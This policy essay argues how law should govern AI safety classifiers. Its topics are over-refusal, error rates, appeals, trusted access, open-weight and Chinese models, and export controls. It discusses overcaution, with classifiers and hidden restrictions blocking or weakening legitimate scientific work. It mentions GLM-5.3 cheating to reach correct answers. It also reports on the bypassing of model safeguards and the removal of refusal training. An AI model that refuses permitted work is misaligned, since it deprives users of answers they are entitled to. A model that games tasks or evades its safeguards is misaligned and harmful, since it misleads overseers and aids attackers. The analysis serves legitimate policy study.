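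One half of the proof is easy. If an algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the policy, the guard simply runs that algorithm.

For the other half, suppose a perfect guard exists and someone wants to know whether the policy forbids a particular text. They can try every combination of prompt and random choices in turn until the model produces that text. The search must end, because the model can produce every text. They then give the text and the prompt that led to it to the guard, which correctly classifies the text because it is perfect. The search and the guard together are therefore an algorithm that decides the policy, so if no such algorithm exists, no perfect guard can exist.

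If a policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could list them and reverse the guard's verdict on each, which would produce an algorithm that decides the policy, and no such algorithm exists. A guard that lets no forbidden text through must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

No algorithm can always tell whether a computer program breaks a ban on ever doing something harmful. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Adding a harmful action to the end of a harmless program produces one that causes harm exactly when the original stops, so an algorithm that could always recognise harmful programs would also solve Turing's problem.

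The theorem is a weaker argument against a rule on toxins. Amer and colleagues extend it to messages that lead a reader to do harm, but only for a hypothetical reader who follows any instructions perfectly and has unlimited time and memory. Real chatbots also limit the length of their answers, so their possible outputs are finite. A perfect guard for those outputs therefore exists in principle, even if it is just a huge table with a verdict for each one, though perhaps nobody knows how to write it.

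The vaccine example raises a more basic problem than undecidability. The theorem assumes that each text is either forbidden or permitted, but a policy may permit an answer for a vaccine researcher and forbid the same answer for an attacker. Unless a guard has more information about the users, it must treat identical conversations alike, so it will be wrong about one of them however much computing power it has.

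The theorem also allows guards that are very good on average. For any realistic mix of questions, there is a guard that blocks everything forbidden and almost none of the legitimate requests people actually make. But a low average error may not protect against attackers, who look for the mistakes. Amer and colleagues calculate the minimum expected loss per use as the chance that the user is an attacker, times the chance that the attacker gets through, times the harm. In the earlier example, 1 in 100,000 questions is malicious and 5% of those get past the classifier. If the ones that got past caused an average of $1 million of harm each, the expected loss would be 50 cents per question, or $50 million across all the questions in the example.

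A monitor that can observe and block every step an AI agent takes can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified list of actions, without predicting anything. For example, a company could stop an agent from connecting to any computer outside an approved list. This favours rules on what AI agents do over rules on what chatbots explain, at least for cyberattacks. Such a monitor doesn't help when the harmful act is giving someone a text, because it must then judge the text.

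### Reasonable care and two kinds of penalty

No company can promise that its model will never give a dangerous answer. If a law required this, every company would eventually break it, and prosecutors could choose whom to charge. Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule state which errors it tolerates, how often, under what kind of use and against what kind of attacker, and who reviews the mistakes. A duty of reasonable care could work this way. A court would ask whether the company had measured both kinds of error and fixed known weaknesses, and a single bad answer wouldn't decide the case.

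A law that punishes only dangerous answers will produce over-refusal. Suppose 50 malicious questions get through and the company is fined $1 million for each. A wider classifier would let through only 10 but would wrongly block another 5 million legitimate questions. It would save $40 million in fines, so the company would adopt it unless each extra wrong block cost more than $8 in lost business. This calculation leaves out the harm to patients who went without a drug.

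Anthropic seems to have faced similar pressure in June. Export controls followed a bypass of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and to restore the model, Anthropic added a classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often. The government had objected to what the model might reveal, but no official had comparable power to object to its refusals.

Legislators could correct the imbalance with a limit on wrong refusals, as China's two-sided test attempts to do. The limit would have to apply to the rate of wrong refusals on a test, because fining a company for each one would require someone to judge every case, which is unworkable. Small tests can't measure the low rates that matter here. If a classifier wrongly blocks none of 300 harmless questions, its true error rate could still be about 1%, which would mean a million wrong blocks in the example. To show with 95% confidence that the rate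 is below 0.05%, a tester would need about 6,000 harmless questions without a single wrong block. The test should include many professional questions, since almost any classifier would do well on easy ones.

In the United States, a legal limit on refusals might also violate a company's free-speech rights. Requiring companies to publish their refusal rates for each field would be easier to defend. A biologist could then choose a model that answers biology questions, and a regulator could see whether a company had achieved a low leak rate by refusing all questions in a field.

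### Who draws the line, and who can challenge it

The constitutional rule against vagueness pushes legislators toward a precise list, which then goes out of date. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, published on cremieux.xyz, an anonymous biologist asks readers to imagine a law that held every new model to Fable 5's original biology restrictions. Students and patients would lose answers to ordinary questions until the legislature amended the law.

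Weidener and colleagues sorted their requests using official lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Such a list identifies a subject, but the danger depends on the task. For example, helping someone produce a listed toxin in quantity is dangerous, even though explaining how doctors treat people poisoned by it is harmless. *BioTIER* (2026), another refusal benchmark, also rejects a simple choice between refusing broad categories of biology and being permissive.

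It would be more practical for the legislature to name the catastrophic harms and let a technical body define the restricted tasks and tolerated error rates. That body should include both weapons experts and scientists whose questions AI models would refuse under its rules. The scientists are needed because an agency that would be blamed for an attack, but not for a medicine that was never developed, would tend to restrict too much. Some of the detailed definitions would have to stay confidential, since publishing them would show attackers which knowledge is most useful. A court or an outside panel with security clearance would need to review those definitions, or the secrecy could hide a ban on subjects that are merely unwelcome.

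Allowing more kinds of requests can reduce over-refusal as much as better detection can. Anthropic reported in September that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards produced 60% fewer false alarms, partly because the company had decided to let the model look for software flaws, though not develop ways to exploit them. Whoever decides which requests are allowed therefore partly determines what counts as an error, so a law that sets a maximum error rate should not let the company alone define which questions are legitimate.

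Users can challenge a refusal only if they know about it. Fable 5 launched with hidden restrictions on work to develop advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made the restrictions visible after AI researchers protested, and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". A hidden restriction may be harder for an attacker to test, but an honest scientist may mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model can do and base an experiment on it.

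Appeals would probably cost less than companies might fear. If users appealed all 500,000 wrong blocks in the example and each appeal took five minutes to review, companies would need about 42,000 hours of work, or roughly 23 full-time staff for a year. Most people wouldn't bother to appeal. Reviewers could quickly restore answers that are safe to give anyone, such as an explanation of mitochondria, but they couldn't tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker by rereading the question.

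### Trusted access and its costs

Through trusted access, the company learns some of what it can't tell from the question alone. Suppose verified users ask half of the 500,000 legitimate questions that the first classifier would block, and 10 of the 1,000 malicious ones. Exempting those users would prevent 250,000 wrong blocks and let through about 10 more malicious questions. That could be an excellent trade, unless those 10 come from trained scientists with laboratories, who are most able to use the answers.

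Companies therefore don't remove all restrictions for verified users. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still monitors for abuse and blocks help with weapons. In 2025, Anthropic said it manually checked whether organisations seeking exemptions from its classifiers were legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure. The security check matters because anyone who stole a trusted account would also get its looser restrictions.

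Verification still can't establish what someone intends. Some of the biologists Anthropic banned worked on projects that a real laboratory might well run, and a state weapons programme can give its scientists genuine credentials. An institution's biosafety committee may know more about a project than an AI company does, so its approval would be better evidence than a job title.

Scientists also give up some privacy. They have to reveal their employer and the purpose of their research, perhaps before publishing or patenting anything, and accept monitoring of their questions. Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would keep the monitored data in storage the customer controls. This would help a drug company with its own cloud systems much more than a graduate student who has only a laptop.

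Researchers outside institutions have the most to lose from these restrictions. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers, but its special access programme accepts only selected institutions that already have a service agreement, and they apply through their account representative. Its specialised biology model is available only to eligible institutions, according to *Request access*, and Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that they need strong security and governance controls. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* is also open only to vetted organisations. An independent scientist, a small company without a security department or a journalist checking a laboratory's claims may have a good reason to ask but no institution to vouch for them.

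In August, Anthropic said that biologists and chemists would remain limited to its Opus models while it built the access programme for its strongest ones. A well-funded laboratory loses some time by waiting, but a researcher who never qualifies could fall permanently behind. If the most capable models speed up science as much as their makers expect, the gap would grow with each release.

A law could reduce this unfairness without telling companies what to answer. It could require any company that restricts answers about a field of science to publish its conditions for access, decide applications by a deadline, explain rejections and allow appeals to someone outside the company. Individuals could qualify through a professional body or a supervising scientist. The government could pay the cost of checking applicants, so that companies wouldn't lose money by admitting small customers.

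Access could also vary by question. Rauba and colleagues propose running a single model at different levels of ability, so that each request gets only as much as it needs. Their method limits the calculations the model can perform and can restore them for the next request. A school pupil asking about cells would use a weaker version than a verified virologist. But a program would still have to judge how much ability each request should get. Like a classifier, it would have to pick out rare attackers without being able to see users' intentions.

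## Whether open-weight and foreign models defeat a national rule

Trusted access works only while a company keeps its model on computers it controls. A government can pass a law that lets it fine OpenAI if ChatGPT explains how to make a toxin, but when someone asks an open-weight model the same question on their own machine, no company gives the answer. How badly this undermines a national rule depends on how good the downloadable models are and how many dangerous people would bother to use one.

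### Safeguards after a download

A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but a user can often reverse it easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of removing the safeguards from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

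Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. The Commerce Department could force Fable 5 offline in June, and Anthropic could rewrite its biology classifiers in August, but neither could withdraw or change a file that thousands of people have copied. People can rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

The same features make open models useful. A hospital can run one without sending patient data to anyone, and no supplier can change or withdraw it in the middle of a study.

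### How far open models trail

Chinese companies publish the most capable open-weight models. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months overall, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI compares that gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found longer lags. It placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, the next leading Chinese model, roughly matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

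| Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | The best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI, according to Digital Watch |
| Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | CAISI |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
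| Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Estimates of how far open models lag probably differ partly because of the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions but only 4 to 6 months on public ones, which developers can train for. The real lag may therefore be closer to eight months than four.

A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in what the models can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 known software flaws. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so on about 20. But it completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts.

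Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 could build complete attack programs by itself. Anthropic had announced the same ability in its own model, Mythos Preview, five months earlier and had kept that model from the general public because of it.

None of these organisations appears to have published a comparable lag for biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other subjects from its cyber results. Some indirect evidence comes from OpenAI, which began treating its models as highly capable in biology in mid-2025. An overall lag of four to eight months would put today's open models well past that point. If their biology skills have kept pace with their general ability, people can already download models that OpenAI would not have released without extra safeguards.

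### The safeguards in current open models

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack program and gave no reason for it. The model answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether the model answered, and some of the answers may have been wrong.

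GLM-5.3 seems no stricter. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it refused none of the offensive tasks set by the security company Irregular. Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but Irregular's test also suggests that the model's safeguards are weak.

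Western open models differ in their safeguards. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from the training data for its gpt-oss models before publishing them in August 2025. Mistral leaves users to add their own controls. But a user can remove an American model's refusals too, so a developer's nationality is little help in predicting what someone can do with its model after downloading it.

### Whether a rule only moves users elsewhere

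A restriction on Claude or ChatGPT prevents only harm that an attacker couldn't do with the best unrestricted model. Opponents of national rules argue that if GLM-5.3 will help with a cyberattack, a law requiring American models to refuse mostly inconveniences honest users and sends some of them to Chinese competitors. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* calls a ban on open models unenforceable and recommends preparing for a world where anyone can download a powerful one.

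The argument that open-weight and foreign models defeat a national rule fits organised criminals well. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The House Homeland Security Committee reported that an attacker also used a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks.

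The argument that open-weight and foreign models defeat a national rule is much weaker for impulsive or unskilled people. Hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons in 2025, even though open models were already free to download. Running a leading open model takes some effort. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, so at one byte each it needs 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home graphics card has. A refusal from a popular chatbot may stop someone who would never rent a server to run an open model. But this protection would weaken if a website offered an unrestricted model that was as easy to use as ChatGPT.

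Even attackers who switch to open models have to wait for those models to catch up, and defenders can use the time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared. Suppose a new AI ability exposes 1,000 flaws and defenders fix 15% of the remaining ones each month. If open models catch up after ten months, about 200 flaws will remain, but if they catch up after four, about 520 will. AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the more recent figure of 4 to 7 months leaves defenders substantially less time.

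A security fix can also reveal the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

Delay is worth less in biology because nobody can patch the human body the way developers patch software. It helps only if governments use the time to stockpile treatments or screen DNA orders. A six-month lead that began today would end before the new US screening policy takes full effect in October 2027.

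### Rules on release

Legislators could regulate the publication of a model instead of its answers. They could then enforce the rule against one identifiable developer, at one moment, without monitoring private conversations. In the United States, the government would have to defend such a rule against the claim that model files are speech, although the New Jersey ruling on gun files suggests that courts might treat model files largely as functional code.

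Existing rules mostly don't cover open-weight and foreign models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary review excludes open models. California's SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reported that by October 20 no released Chinese model was estimated to have exceeded that threshold. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25. That is above the EU's threshold, so the European Commission could order a developer to withdraw such a model, but it couldn't recall copies already downloaded.

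**Testing before publication.** Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's files by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the company worked with outside security partners it had vetted. The weak safeguards that Fasano and colleagues found a month later suggest that testing achieves little unless a model can fail the test. A useful test would also examine a copy without safeguards, since attackers will use one. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss by training a copy to be as dangerous as possible, and concluded that even this version fell short of its "high" risk level.

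Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous information, but the information remains in the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues instead removed text about biological threats from the training data. Their models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with some 300 million tokens (word fragments) of further training, far more than other safeguards had withstood, and filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated tests. But the models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, so a search tool might provide what had been filtered out. The models tested had only 6.9 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for one more than forty times larger.

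Filtering training data probably suits biology better than hacking, because much of the skill needed to attack software is ordinary programming skill. Filtering also removes knowledge that vaccine researchers use, and a trusted access programme cannot restore it to the filtered model. A developer could, however, keep an unfiltered version for those researchers on its own computers.

The largest models don't fit on home computers, so most people use them through a website or a rented server. A law could require any company that offers such a model to the public to add classifiers and act against persistent misuse, as the model's developer would. Z.ai already sells through American cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, so such a law would cover some Chinese models without Beijing's help. A sharing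 site such as Hugging Face could also refuse to list untested models.

A company that only rents out computers is harder to regulate, because it can't see what a customer's model says without inspecting the customer's data. Hosting duties also won't cover small models that people run on their own computers, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware catch up with the frontier within a year. Hosting duties would therefore extend the delay for casual users but do little against a foreign host that ignored them.

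**Import and procurement limits.** The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on October 1, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, MeriTalk reported. This could protect agencies from hidden flaws, but it would hardly affect a poisoner using a model on a personal computer. A general import ban would be hard to enforce because anyone can copy the model files. It would also raise the First Amendment problem in *Lamont*, where the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive a foreign publication.

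### China's rules and the models it publishes abroad

China's rules on outputs apply to services offered to the public inside China, so a company doesn't have to run the refusal test before releasing a model's weights abroad. The weights will still reflect some of the training done for the Chinese market. But the official tests focus on politics and don't mention weapons or poisons, which is consistent with GLM-5.2 answering sensitive biology questions.

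Draft Chinese export rules dated October 16 would require a licence to export the core technology, including the weights, of models that used at least 10^26 operations in training, have at least 2 trillion parameters, or rank in the global top ten in certain abilities. Kimi K3 would need a licence because it has 2.8 trillion parameters. GLM-5.3, the model that most worries American officials, is far below the parameter threshold and would need one only if it met the vague top-ten test.

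The draft also exempts technology that is already public and may automatically authorise open-source releases, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions On The Export Of Advanced* (2026). *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, an article in the state-run Global Times, describes this as "immediate approval upon filing". Beijing would therefore learn of most open-model releases through the licence but would not prevent them.

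The draft would also ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The automatic authorisation covers only restricted technologies, so a developer could not rely on it to export a banned one. None of the AI entries Akin lists concerns answers about pathogens or poisons.

The controls were still a proposal on December 3, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), but exporters already have to register. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax have done so for open releases and overseas licensing. Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models before release, and that Alibaba withheld the weights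 of its newest flagship. The draft controls may not be the only cause, since Tencent's chief AI scientist gave a safety reason, but they have probably done more to restrain Chinese open models than any American rule has.

### What an international agreement would need to cover

A useful agreement would need to define the abilities that make a model too dangerous to publish, and require tests on copies without safeguards. It would also have to cover distillation and the theft of closed models, because both can reproduce a model's abilities without its safeguards. It would have to include the United States, China, and any other country whose developers come close to the frontier. Limiting the agreement to CBRN weapons and serious cyberattacks would keep China's rules on political speech out of it.

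Governments could easily check one part of compliance, since anyone can download and test a published open-weight model. But a model can't be withdrawn once it is published, so governments would need notice before a release. British and American testers published their results on Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before Moonshot planned to release the model's files. A similar exchange with Chinese testers could be a practical start.

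The two governments share at least one fear, that non-state groups will attack critical infrastructure. China's Commerce Ministry justified its draft partly by that risk, The Straits Times reported. In September the United States and China agreed on a framework for consultation on AI and a crisis line, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* (2026). A crisis line may help after an attack, but it doesn't settle which models either country's companies may publish.

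Commercial rivalry will make that harder to agree on. President Xi Jinping urged support for open source at a conference in Shanghai in July, while also warning about the advance of AI, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee regards Chinese open models as a deliberate attempt to make other countries dependent, and wants the United States to build open models that can compete.
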